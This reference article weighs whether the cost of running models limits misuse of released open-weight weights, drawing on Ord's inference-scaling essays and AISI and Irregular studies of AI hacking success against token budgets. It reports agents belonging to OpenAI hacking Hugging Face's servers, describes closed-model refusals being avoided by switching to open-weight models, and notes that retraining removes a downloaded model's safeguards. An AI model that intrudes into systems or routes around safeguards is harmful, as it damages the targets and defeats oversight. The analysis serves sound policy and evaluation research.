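# Whether dangerous AI capabilities that need heavy inference compute pose a different risk from released model weights

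## What weights, inference and deployment are, and what is being asked

To misuse an artificial intelligence (AI) model, a person needs access to a capable model and enough computing power to run it. Debate over the release of models has mostly concerned access, and whether a developer should let anyone download its model or keep it on the developer's own machines. Computing power seemed less important when a typical answer cost very little to produce. It matters more now because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), recent gains in capability have come increasingly from refinements after initial training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. Some abilities may appear only when a model runs for a long time or in many copies, which takes money and chips. The questions are whether that expense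 makes a freely downloadable model less dangerous, and whether limits on large-scale running would prevent more misuse than limits on release.

### Weights, tokens and agents

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength. The weights are the numbers that record those strengths. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts billions of weights to improve the network's output. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the finished weights are a set of files that cost almost nothing to copy. Anyone with the weights and suitable chips can run the model and alter it.

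The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and serves users through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", though most of their developers do not publish the training code or data. Some arrangements fall in between, such as APIs that let customers train a hosted model further on their own examples. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) places the critical boundary at the point where the public can download the weights, because the developer loses operational control there.

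Inference is the running of a trained model. A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that average somewhat less than an English word. From the text so far, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next; the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A common rule of thumb puts the computation at about two arithmetic operations per weight per token, or C ≈ 2NT, where N is the number of weights in use and T the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion active weights that processes a million tokens therefore performs about 2 × 10^17 operations. (The rule leaves out a further cost that grows with the length of the text.)

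A model can give better answers when it uses more tokens. Reasoning systems write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they give a final answer. A user can also run the same model on the same problem many times and keep whichever attempt works. Testers limit token use with a token budget, the most tokens a model may use in one attempt. For the hacking tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt and five attempts per task on short, self-contained tasks. It allowed 100 million tokens per run on a simulated attack against a whole corporate network, which is roughly 75 million words if a token is three quarters of a word. A model that fails within one of these budgets might succeed with a larger one.

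Budgets reach these sizes because of agents. An agent is a model that works in a loop. At each step it receives a goal and a record of what has happened so far, then produces an action, such as a command or a web search, and the result is added to the record. The model has to process the whole growing record again at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the record is only 200,000 tokens long after 200 steps, but the model has processed about 20 million tokens in total (1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200)). Operators can store and reuse much of the intermediate computation, so the cost rises more slowly than the token count. A multi-agent system, in which several agents divide a job or check each other's work, multiplies the total again. Ten such agents would process about 200 million tokens, not counting the messages they send one another.

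### What a developer loses by releasing weights

Every request to a hosted model passes through machines that the developer controls, so the developer can check who its customers are, filter inputs and outputs, look for patterns of abuse, limit how fast an account may send requests, and ban accounts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned accounts after finding that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. But users sometimes get a hosted model to answer requests it would normally refuse, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that customers who train a hosted model further can also override its guardrails. A developer that notices such a failure can still tighten the safeguards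 or withdraw the model.

A developer loses this control when it releases a model's weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two decisions by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published. Download sites can remove a model, which deters casual users, but nobody can delete the existing copies. Publishing weights is therefore irreversible, while a developer that keeps them private can still publish them later. Anyone with a copy can switch off any filters that came with it and retrain the model until it stops refusing requests. How much harder developers can make this is a separate and disputed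 question.

Theft of model weights would have the same effect, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025.

A developer that releases a model's weights loses its other controls and can no longer see how much people use the model. If a customer runs a thousand agents on a hosted model, the usage appears in the developer's billing records. If the same person runs them on downloaded weights, the only outsider in a position to notice is whoever rents out the chips, and there may be no one if the person owns the chips.

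### Misuse and uplift

Misuse here means deliberately using a model to cause harm. It excludes accidents and cases in which a model does damage its user never intended.

Uplift is the amount by which a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the means the person already had. If someone would succeed one time in ten with a search engine and three times in ten with both the search engine and the model, the uplift is 20 percentage points. A specialist who would have succeeded anyway gets almost none. Marginal risk is the risk that releasing a new model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. An open-weight model that is only as capable as one already in circulation may add very little.

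Because uplift depends on the person, any claim about the cost of inference needs to specify whose budget it refers to. Zhang proposes that evaluators describe potential attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. Money and infrastructure most directly affect whether an attacker can meet the cost of inference, but time matters too, because a patient attacker can sometimes run a modest machine for weeks instead of renting a large cluster for a day.

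### Restrictions on weights, on deployment and on compute

Policy discussions often confuse three measures that act on different things. One of these is a weight restriction, under which the developer does not publish a model's weights and guards them against theft. The model's abilities can still spread, because a competitor can acquire part of them by training its own model on the closed model's outputs, a technique called distillation.

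A deployment restriction is a developer's limit on who may use its hosted model, for what purpose and how much. Bans, filters and usage caps are examples. These restrictions constrain people only to the extent that they rely on that developer's service.

A compute restriction limits who may buy or rent the chips needed to run models at scale, for instance through export controls or identity checks by cloud companies. Other rules use the amount of computation to decide which models deserve scrutiny, without limiting access to chips. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

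CBS News reports that agents belonging to OpenAI hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. When Hugging Face tried to reverse-engineer the attack, the safeguards on advanced closed models, including Claude Opus, misclassified the work as an attempted exploit and blocked it. The company turned to open-weight models instead. Hugging Face was defending itself, but an attacker could get around a hosted model's refusal in the same way, given weights good enough for the job. If the investigation had needed more computation than Hugging Face could buy or rent, however, having the weights would not have solved the problem.

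The conclusion from the example holds only under two conditions. First, the downloadable model has to be good enough, which depends on the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. Second, the job has to need chips that somebody can control in practice. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes this point about rules based on computation in general, which offer few ways to control smaller open-weight models that people run on consumer hardware.

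### Two meanings of "needs heavy inference"

The statement that some harm "needs heavy inference" can mean that a single success takes a great deal of computation, or that the harm becomes serious only after a great many successes. A little notation keeps these apart. Let c be the cost of one attempt, p the chance that the attempt succeeds, and n the number of successes the harm requires. The cost per success, meaning total spending on all attempts divided by the number that succeed, then averages c/p, and the expected cost of the whole undertaking is n × c/p. On the first meaning c/p is large, and on the second n is. (If p is zero, no budget helps, and what the attacker lacks is a better model.)

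Suppose an intruder wants one way into one well-defended company, each attempt uses 100 million tokens, and one attempt in ten works. One success then takes a billion tokens on average. A fraudster who sends tailored emails might need only 500 tokens for a convincing message, but a scheme that needs two million messages also uses a billion tokens.

The totals match, but a shortage of compute would affect the fraudster and the intruder very differently. With a tenth of the tokens, the fraudster still sends 200,000 messages and runs a smaller fraud, while the intruder gets one attempt, which has a nine in ten chance of failing. The fraudster can also split the work among many small machines or accounts, since no message depends on another, while a long intrusion is harder to divide. However, a success that takes a lot of inference may be needed only once. Code that exploits a flaw in a widely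 used program can work on many unpatched copies with little or no further inference, so c/p is large but n is one.

Ord (2025) similarly distinguishes running a model at scale from getting high performance on a few tasks. He does so in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, where he argues that heavier inference would make it somewhat less important who holds the weights.

### What evidence would settle the question

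A model with released weights can still need heavy inference compute. The strongest open-weight models tend to be free to download and expensive to run. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "don't cost anything besides the compute needed to run them". The risk of misuse depends on how much the cost of that compute hinders people who already have the weights.

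Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open-weight models take so much computation and expertise to run and retrain that the risk is concentrated among well-resourced actors. They also note that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result for everyone else. Later users then don't have to tamper with the model themselves, but they need the same chips to run it as they would the original. *The Open-Weight Paradox* disagrees that the risk is so concentrated, arguing that it is becoming less safe to assume that only large actors can make meaningful use of open-weight models.

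Several findings would support the view that running cost is a real barrier, and that restricting compute could therefore prevent misuse that restricting weights has failed to prevent. Success at harmful tasks would stay near zero on budgets that most attackers can afford and rise only on much larger ones. The cost per success would stay high even as the price of a token fell. The models that manage these tasks would need hardware that few people own and that sellers can track. Real incidents would include people who had capable weights but gave up or scaled down because they lacked compute.

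The opposite view, that possession of the weights is what matters, would be stronger with evidence that models succeed on small budgets or consumer machines, that prices fall fast enough to make this year's expensive attack cheap next year, or that a single success is enough to cause grave harm. It would also be stronger if open-weight models soon caught up with closed ones, because a closed developer's bans and filters would then protect for only a short time.

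Some evidence would count against both restrictions. If studies found that models help little with a given harm at any compute budget, perhaps because the hard part is laboratory work, neither restriction would prevent much of that harm. And if attackers mostly ran their heaviest jobs on hosted models, through stolen or fraudulent accounts, the developers' own deployment restrictions would be the first place to look for a remedy.

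## Theoretical arguments about inference cost and released weights

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argues that a shift towards inference would make it less important who holds a model's weights. He published the argument twice in 2025, more cautiously the second time. The first version, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, February 2025), starts from reports that training runs much larger than the one behind GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, had brought only modest gains. OpenAI had also announced o1, a reasoning model whose score on a hard mathematics test rose as it used more computation on each problem. Ord asks what would follow if most further progress came from inference, and his answer depends on whether developers use the inference to serve users or to train the next model.

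### Stolen weights and the bill for running them

Suppose that training compute stays at GPT-4's level while developers spend 100 times more inference on each request. A thief who copies the weights avoids the cost of training a GPT-4-level model. That saving does not grow as the hosted service improves, because the improvement comes from inference. Ord cites figures from the research group Epoch AI that imply the saving falls by a factor of about four each year as chips and training methods get better. The thief still has to pay for inference, which at the scale of today's leading services would cost far more than the original training.

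Ord applies the same reasoning to open-weight models. The developer has already paid for any ability that comes from pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. If a model needs long runs to reach the same level, users must pay for those runs each time they use it. Ord concludes that open-weight models that depend on long runs would be less valuable to their users and less dangerous as a way to spread harmful capabilities.

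If each task takes 100 times more inference, a fixed stock of chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once.

The conclusion about theft holds only for someone who runs the model a great deal. In an appendix to his essay, Ord considers a GPT-4-level model trained on 10^13 tokens that writes about 1,000 tokens per answer. By his rough arithmetic, inference has used more compute than training after about 10^10 answers, or after 10^8 answers if each is 100 times longer. But a thief who needs only 1,000 of these longer answers uses 10^8 tokens, one hundred-thousandth of the number used in training. For this thief, the weights still account for nearly all of the system's value. Ord observes that someone with a single question could spend trillions of tokens on it before total compute rose appreciably.

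### The exchange rate between training and inference

To compare the two kinds of computation, Ord gives a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, meaning factors of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Ord's example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps). If a user runs it with 10^4 times the normal amount of inference compute, the rule gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The model should therefore perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. It could fall under a legal threshold based on training compute and still perform like a model above it.

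The figure of 0.7 is a rough middle value. Ord cites work by Andy Jones and by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, according to which ten times more inference often helps as much as 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude of extra pre-training. The result in the example varies a hundredfold across that range, from 10^26 FLOP at the low end to 10^28 at the high end.

The rule also gives the extra inference an older model needs to match a newer one. A model with ten times less training needs about 27 times more inference (10^(1/0.7)), and a model with a hundred times less needs about 720 times more. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, the same answer would cost 27 cents from the first model and $7.20 from the second. At 10,000 times the usual inference, an answer would cost $100. An attacker with one important question can afford that, but a fraudster who wanted a million such answers would need $100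 million.

The rule also gives heavy users a reason to want better weights. A model trained with ten times the compute needs 27 times fewer tokens for the same result. Each token takes more compute, because the usual recipe in Ord's appendix also makes the model about three times larger, but total inference compute still falls by a factor of about eight. Stolen weights can therefore save a thief inference compute as well as training compute. Ord's scenario leaves this out because it assumes that training has stopped advancing, so a thief would find little to steal that is better than what is already available.

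This arithmetic has limits. Ord notes that many techniques for using extra inference reach a plateau, after which more computation brings no improvement, and that raising the plateau takes substantial research. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual inference might waste most of it. Companies were making progress, however. On a set of abstract puzzles, OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much computation as the small reasoning model o1-mini. Part of the ability to use extra inference comes from training a model to reason productively for longer, so it is in the weights. Someone with money for chips but poor weights may therefore gain very little from buying more computation.

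Extra inference also helps with some tasks much more than others. Ord expects the largest gains on tasks where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time. Hacking fits this description well, since code that exploits a flaw either works or fails and software can test thousands of attempts. Testing a laboratory protocol this way requires doing the experiment. Extra inference should therefore help more with hacking than with biology, although Ord does not make this comparison.

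### What Ord changed in October 2025

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in London, published the later version of Ord's argument. In it, Ord writes that inference scaling would "somewhat lower" the importance of open-weight models and of guarding closed ones, whereas the earlier version said "lower". He keeps the example of the 10^24 FLOP model but drops the formula with 0.7 in it. He says only that ten times more inference can have the same effect as three to ten times more pre-training, though the gains often plateau after a few orders of magnitude.

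In his most important addition, Ord now grants that inference scaling might increase some misuse risks, because an attacker may need high performance on only a few tasks, such as providing information that would help someone acquire chemical or biological weapons. If performance rises with inference, more models can reach the level such a task requires.

Suppose a dangerous task needs the performance of a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. Without extra inference, only the few developers with models that large have to worry about it. If users can make up the difference with 10,000 times more inference, every model trained with about 10^24 FLOP could be used for the task, including models whose weights have been public for years. Withholding the newest model then protects less, and nobody can withdraw the weights that are already public. This point is separate from the saving on training costs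 and has the opposite implication. Any single set of weights matters less to the attacker, but developers who release weights have to consider what people could do with them at much larger inference budgets. Ord therefore recommends that regulators assume significant inference budgets when they judge models by their capabilities.

Ord also expects identity checks on cloud customers, monitoring of data centres and export controls on chips to become less effective at controlling the spread of AI. This is because training benefits from having all its chips in one data centre, whereas inference can run in many places and many companies can supply it. His argument therefore supports the view that heavy inference makes weights somewhat less important, but not the view that governments should restrict compute instead.

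### When developers spend inference during training

The argument changes if a developer uses long inference runs to improve its next model. In the simplest version, the developer has an existing model attempt many mathematics or programming problems, keeps the solutions that a computer can confirm, and trains a new model on them. A more ambitious version repeats two steps, amplification and distillation. Amplification uses extra inference to get better answers from a model than it gives unaided. Distillation trains a new model to produce those answers directly, and that model is the starting point for the next round.

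Ord illustrates the process with AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind built to play the board game Go. For any position, its neural network estimated which moves a skilled player would choose and who would win. The network began with random weights, so its first estimates were poor. The program played 25,000 games against itself, and before each move it ran the network thousands of times to explore how the game might continue. This search produced better moves than the network alone, but each move took much more computation. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves that the search favoured and the results of the games. The improved network made the search better in the next round.

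After 40 days and 29 million games, the program with search had an estimated rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, which ranks players by their results against one another. The best humans had ratings in the low 3,000s. Without search, the network reached 3,055, about the level of a human professional. Anyone with a copy of the final weights could have had a professional-level player by running the network once per move, because DeepMind had already done the computation for the millions of games. But search added more than 2,100 points, so distillation had moved only part of the program's strength into the weights.

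The developer would have a language model reason at length, then train a successor to give the same final answers without the intermediate steps. Ord is unsure that repeated rounds would work, because progress might stop early, or each round might need a larger model or take too long. In October he added that laboratories had not yet shown success with this method on language models, and that it might work in mathematics and coding but not elsewhere.

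Ord calls the effects of this scenario on governance ambiguous and does not discuss how it would change the importance of weights. But his reasoning about who pays implies that weights would matter more, because the developer pays for the inference once, during training, and everyone who later copies the weights benefits without paying for it. Ord also expects that companies could greatly improve their internal models without anyone outside knowing. This would make theft more worrying, since a thief might take a capability that nobody outside the company had prepared for.

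In practice, developers use inference both to produce training data and to improve a finished model's answers. Reports that Ord cites suggest that OpenAI trained o3 partly on data from many runs of o1, yet o3 also used a great deal of computation on each hard problem. A model's weights can thus contain the results of earlier inference, while the model still needs more inference to perform at its best. Testing successive open-weight models on a small, fixed token budget is one way to tell how far ability is moving into the weights. If new models can do on that budget what older models could do only on a large one, an attacker's running costs are falling even when the price per token stays the same.

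### Poorly funded attackers and control over chips

Anton Leicht argues in *The Politics of Inference Scaling* that malicious people with few resources would gladly run a free model on their own machine, or use a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, but would not generally pay for expensive infrastructure. If the most capable systems need large clusters of chips, such people have to go to one of the few companies that own those clusters. These companies are fairly good at blocking attempts to bypass their safeguards, face liability and regulation, and have commercial reasons not to serve criminals. Leicht therefore thinks the shift to inference looks good for preventing misuse "in the short term".

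He does not expect the relief to last, because he thinks costs will fall until people can again run capable models outside the big clusters. He worries that legislators will meanwhile write broad exemptions for open-source models into laws meant for risks several years away. He also warns that governments could use the concentration of computing power to monitor or restrict ordinary users.

Leicht's picture of attackers is plausible, but he offers no data on their budgets. He also moves quickly from the cost of a cluster to the conclusion that attackers would depend on a leading AI company. Someone who has downloaded the weights can rent chips by the hour from a cloud company, which need not apply the filters that an AI developer would. Leicht and Ord also disagree about how easy the computation would be to police. Leicht expects a small number of clusters that governments could lock down,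 while Ord expects more suppliers in more places.

The disagreement depends largely on whether the attacker can divide the work. Each copy of a model needs enough chips to hold the weights and process tokens, but a hundred copies can run in a hundred buildings if they seldom have to communicate, so a large amount of inference doesn't require a large installation. Leicht's account fits best when a single copy is too big for ordinary hardware, or when the attacker has to finish a long job quickly.

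Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue more broadly in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states should keep advanced AI chips away from rogue actors, much as they do with the ingredients of nuclear and chemical weapons. Their argument concerns compute in general, not inference specifically, so it only indirectly supports the idea that running costs hold back weaker actors. They do not offer chip control as a replacement for guarding weights, and they say the public release of weights that could help people build weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower.

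In a post about the paper, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Hendrycks (2025) argues that powerful states can deter one another, but nobody can reliably deter terrorists, so states have to deny them the means. He recommends measures including cameras and inspections in data centres, records of who owns each chip, and security features in the chips themselves. These would stop rogue states and non-state actors from acquiring "large amounts of compute", but would do little against a harm that needs a handful of chips. For that, the strategy relies on its other two measures, secrecy for the weights of the most advanced models and safeguards at AI companies.

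### Four objections to relying on running costs

Some harms need only a little advice. Suppose a person trying to make a weapon asks a model 200 questions and each answer takes 5,000 tokens. That is a million tokens, which would cost $5 at an assumed price of $5 per million. If good advice took 100 times more reasoning, it would still cost only $500. The best reply is that the person may lack laboratory skills, materials or a safe place to work, and so may fail even with excellent instructions. That could make the danger smaller than it seems, but not because of running costs, so the objection succeeds for harms of this kind.

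An attacker can also devote an entire budget, such as a billion tokens, to a single network, whereas a company has to spread its chips over millions of customers. Ord makes a similar point about someone who uses 100,000 times as much inference on a few important tasks. Defenders of the cost argument can reply that the benefit of extra attempts may plateau. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success and 300 give 95%. But attempts by the same model often fail for the same reason, such as a gap in its knowledge, and then more attempts help little. Tests that vary the token budget can measure how much concentrated spending helps.

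Falling inference prices create a problem specific to released weights, because the developer cannot recall the weights when misuse becomes cheaper. Ord quotes a fourfold yearly decline in the cost of training a GPT-4-level model. If inference costs fell at the same rate, an attack that costs $1 million today would cost less than $1,000 in five years. The delay still has value, because defenders can use the time to repair software or improve screening of orders for dangerous materials, and they get cheaper inference too. The newest capabilities may also stay expensive for a while after each advance. But a decision to release weights because misuse is too expensive has to hold at future prices as well as current ones.

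Finally, a well-funded group could pass on the gains from heavy inference through distillation. It could run a model for a long time on a class of hacking problems, train a smaller model on the solutions and publish it, and everyone else would then avoid most of the expense. But the group would need many correct solutions, a way to check them and the skill to train a model, and the smaller model may still be much weaker than the original, just as AlphaGo Zero was much weaker without search. If the solutions come from a closed model, its developer may also notice the purchases and stop them. These obstacles offer the most protection in fields where answers are hard to check, so running costs are a less lasting barrier in programming, where checking is easy.

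### A condition for when compute or weights matter more

A simple inequality, devised for this reference, brings these considerations together. It adds a fixed cost and a token budget to the earlier formula for expected cost, n × c/p. An actor with budget B succeeds, on average, if

F + N × c(b)/s(b) ≤ B

Here F is the fixed cost of access, including the cost of a usable model and any hardware the actor has to buy. N is again the number of successes required. The spending per attempt, c(b), and the success rate, s(b), now depend on the token budget b, and the actor can choose the b that minimizes the total.

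The following invented figures are for an intrusion into a company network, with tokens priced at $5 per million and each attempt using its whole budget.

| Token budget per attempt, b | Spending per attempt, c(b) | Success rate, s(b) | Cost per success, c(b)/s(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $5 | 0% | none possible |
| 10 million | $50 | 0.5% | $10,000 |
| 100 million | $500 | 10% | $5,000 |
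| 1 billion | $5,000 | 20% | $25,000 |

The cheapest way to get a success is to use 100 million tokens per attempt. Attempts with smaller budgets fail too often, and a billion-token attempt costs ten times as much but is only twice as likely to succeed. A tester who made 20 attempts with 10 million tokens each would have a 90% chance of seeing no successes, and might wrongly conclude that the model could not do the job.

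If access costs $1,000, a successful intrusion costs $6,000 on average. An attacker with only $3,000 can still buy four attempts, which together have a 34% chance of at least one success. Limited compute therefore makes this attacker less likely to succeed but does not rule out success.

Compute is the main obstacle when N or F is large. A thousand separate intrusions at these rates would cost about $5 million, and doubling the price of inference would add almost $5 million. F becomes large if, for example, cloud companies refuse to rent to the attacker, who then has to buy a $300,000 machine. Someone who wants one intrusion may give up, even though each attempt costs little, while a criminal group that plans hundreds can spread the machine's cost over all of them. Identity checks by cloud companies would therefore discourage small one-off attackers most, provided that the model cannot run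 on hardware they already own.

Access to weights is the main obstacle when s(b) is zero at every budget the actor can afford. Suppose the table describes a closed model, and the best open-weight model never succeeds, however long it runs. More chips then don't help the attacker, but publishing the closed model's weights would make an intrusion possible for $6,000. If the open-weight model instead succeeds in 1% of attempts with 100 million tokens, a successful intrusion with it costs $51,000. Publishing the closed model's weights would then matter mainly to attackers with budgets between $6,000 and $51,000, since richer ones could manage without them and poorer ones would still usually fail.

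The inequality omits several costs and savings. It includes the full cost of the work for every success, so it overstates the total when an attacker can reuse one exploit. It counts only the money lost on failures, although every failed intrusion also gives the defender another chance to notice and respond. Laboratory work and other physical steps add further expenses, and an actor who can pay for all the necessary inference may still fail at them.

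## Experiments that vary the token budget on hacking tasks

Whether running costs hold an attacker back depends on s(b), a model's success rate when each attempt may use b tokens. Researchers have measured this curve directly for hacking. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports the results of joint work with Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills.

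### Runs of up to 50 million tokens

Each organisation tested leading models, some from before November 2025 and some from that month, on exercises from its own private collection. In each exercise, the model must solve a self-contained security problem, and the testing software can check immediately whether it has succeeded. According to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, experts design each of the company's exercises to test one basic skill, and Irregular keeps the exercises secret so that models are less likely to memorise the answers.

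AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, while Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or passes through the agent's loop. A run of 50 million tokens far exceeds a model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Both organisations therefore used a form of compaction, in which software condenses the earlier part of the record so the model can continue.

AISI found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. Recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow, while older models gained less. AISI suggests, as an illustration, that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which works out to about 5.4 points per doubling. Doubling the budget from 2 million tokens requires 2 million more per attempt, while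 doubling it from 50 million would require 50 million more.

About 8% of AISI's exercises gave way only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

These long runs were cheap. With the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and less than $60 for the most expensive one. Irregular's average cost per run ranged from under $1 on easy exercises to $20 on medium and most hard ones, and came close to $100 on a few hard ones. If only one in 50 attempts succeeded, at $10 each, a success would cost about $500. The expense matters more to testers, who have to repeat many exercises on many models, than to an attacker who wants one success on a problem of this size. Attacking a whole organisation is a much larger job than solving one of these exercises.

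The samples were large enough to establish the trend but too small to measure success rates precisely. AISI also could not fully separate the model's effect from that of the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its record. But old and new models differed even with the same type of scaffold, which suggests that the ability to use a large budget depends on the model.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026) provided fuller data. Ten OpenAI and Anthropic models, from o3 (April 2025) to Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), made five attempts at each of 71 exercises, again with up to 50 million tokens. All ten were still improving at the limit, by the lenient standard of gaining at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. The test therefore did not find the most that any of these models could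 do.

A tester can draw the whole curve of success rate against token budget from one set of long runs. A run that first solves its task after κ tokens counts as a success at every budget of κ or more, so the success rate at budget b is the share of runs with κ ≤ b.

### Cost per success

Irregular proposed cost per success as a measure of whether an attack makes economic sense. When the two organisations plotted cost per success against token budget for some of their difficult exercises, the curves fell and then rose, as in the invented example of a network intrusion above. Small budgets cut off most attempts before they reach a solution. At large budgets, most of the attempts still running have made a fatal mistake, followed a dead end or met a problem the model cannot solve, so more tokens raise the cost without adding many successes.

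If success rises with the logarithm of the budget, the cheapest point comes early. Suppose that attempts begin to succeed at b₀ tokens and that

s(b) = k × ln(b/b₀)

where k sets how quickly success rises. If every attempt uses its whole budget, a success takes b/s(b) tokens on average. That quantity is smallest at b = e × b₀, or about 2.7 times the smallest budget that ever works. (Successful attempts stop early, which moves the true minimum somewhat further out.) With AISI's illustrative figures, attempts of 2 million tokens cost 40 million tokens per success, and attempts of 50 million cost up to 167 million. Someone who wants as many successes as possible for the money should therefore make many fairly short attempts and abandon those that drag on.

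That advice can fail for a particular target, because the success rates are averages over many exercises. A rate of 5% could mean that one in 20 attempts succeeds on every exercise, or that every attempt succeeds on one exercise in 20 and none succeeds on the other 19. In the second case, repeating short attempts on those 19 wastes money. A criminal who is willing to break into any company can try many and profit from the easy ones, at close to the lowest cost per success. A spy who needs access to one well-built system may have to pay for the long runs, and may still fail.

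### Token budgets and human working time

Testers often summarise a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task it completes with a given probability, measured by how long a skilled person would take. They time experts on each task or ask for estimates, fit a curve to the model's success rate against task length, and find the length at which the curve crosses the chosen probability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task. This means the model should succeed four times in five on similar exercises that take an expert 16 minutes, however long the model itself takes.

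AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a follow-up from mid-2026, found that a token budget 20 times larger made the estimated 80% horizon six or seven times longer. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the horizon at the frontier rose from about 2 hours to about 14 hours, and one recent model's rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

The figure of 14 hours is an extrapolation, because the longest exercise in the collection takes an expert 12 hours. Only six exercises take eight hours or more. AISI timed people on just over a third of the exercises and relied on expert estimates for the others. Horizons can also differ by a large factor between kinds of task and between the groups of people used for comparison, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the research non-profit METR.

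Long tasks need large budgets partly because they contain more work. For 78 hacking exercises and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the human working time with the fewest tokens that any model had needed. The two follow a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^α, with α between about 0.7 and 1.0

The fitted exponent, α, is between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long takes a model about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. Wasteful runs are unlikely to fully explain this trend, because AISI looked only at the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task. Individual tasks varied a good deal around the trend. AISI also gives round numbers: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These rise faster than the fitted trend, under which a 40-hour week should take only 13 to 40 times as many tokens as one hour, so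 they are at best a rough guide.

With 20 times the tokens, the horizon grew only six- or sevenfold. If length were the only obstacle, the power law would predict growth of at least 20-fold. Models evidently fail at many long tasks for reasons other than a shortage of tokens. The horizon also measures reliable success, whereas the power law is based on the best run by any model.

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates two reasons for rising inference bills. Models may be doing bigger jobs, which would also cost more if a person did them, or they may be using more computation relative to the human cost of the same job. An exponent of 1 or less fits the first explanation, because the tokens needed per hour of human work don't rise as the job gets longer. A long intrusion can therefore need many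 tokens and still be cheap compared with hiring a skilled person for the same number of hours. The token bill might not do much to deter someone who would otherwise have to pay for that skill.

### Newer models with small and large budgets

In the hacking experiments, newer models gain more from the same increase in token budget. For models from the past year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. These results fit less neatly with Ord's rule of thumb, which treats extra inference as a substitute for extra training at a fixed rate. Attackers who can afford long runs therefore have another reason to want better weights, beyond the token savings that Ord's rule implies.

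McFadyen and colleagues divided the improvement between model generations into reach, reliability and efficiency. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model succeeded in at least two of five attempts. For tasks within reach, reliability was the share of attempts that succeeded, and efficiency was the number of output tokens the model used to solve them. On the hacking exercises, newer models improved in all three respects, and most of the gain in reach came on harder exercises. Across six benchmarks, reach and reliability improved more consistently than efficiency did. AISI notes that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the collection.

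Models have also improved quickly on a small fixed budget, which suggests that more of their ability now comes from the weights. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the 80% horizon with 2.5 million tokens had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace it would grow sevenfold in about 13 months, roughly the same gain as from using 20 times as many tokens today. Someone who can afford only a twentieth of the tokens a hacking task now requires might therefore be able to complete it with better models in a little over a year. Someone who relies on downloaded weights would also have to wait for open-weight models to catch up with the frontier.

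The latest models were ahead of this trend. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest exercises on every attempt, according to AISI. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. These results are hard to reconcile with a frontier horizon of about 2 hours on the same budget, but the fitted curve also reflects failures on shorter exercises, and a handful of long exercises is too few to determine it. The results do show that exercises that take an expert a full day no longer always require tens of millions of tokens.

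### A simulated attack on a corporate network

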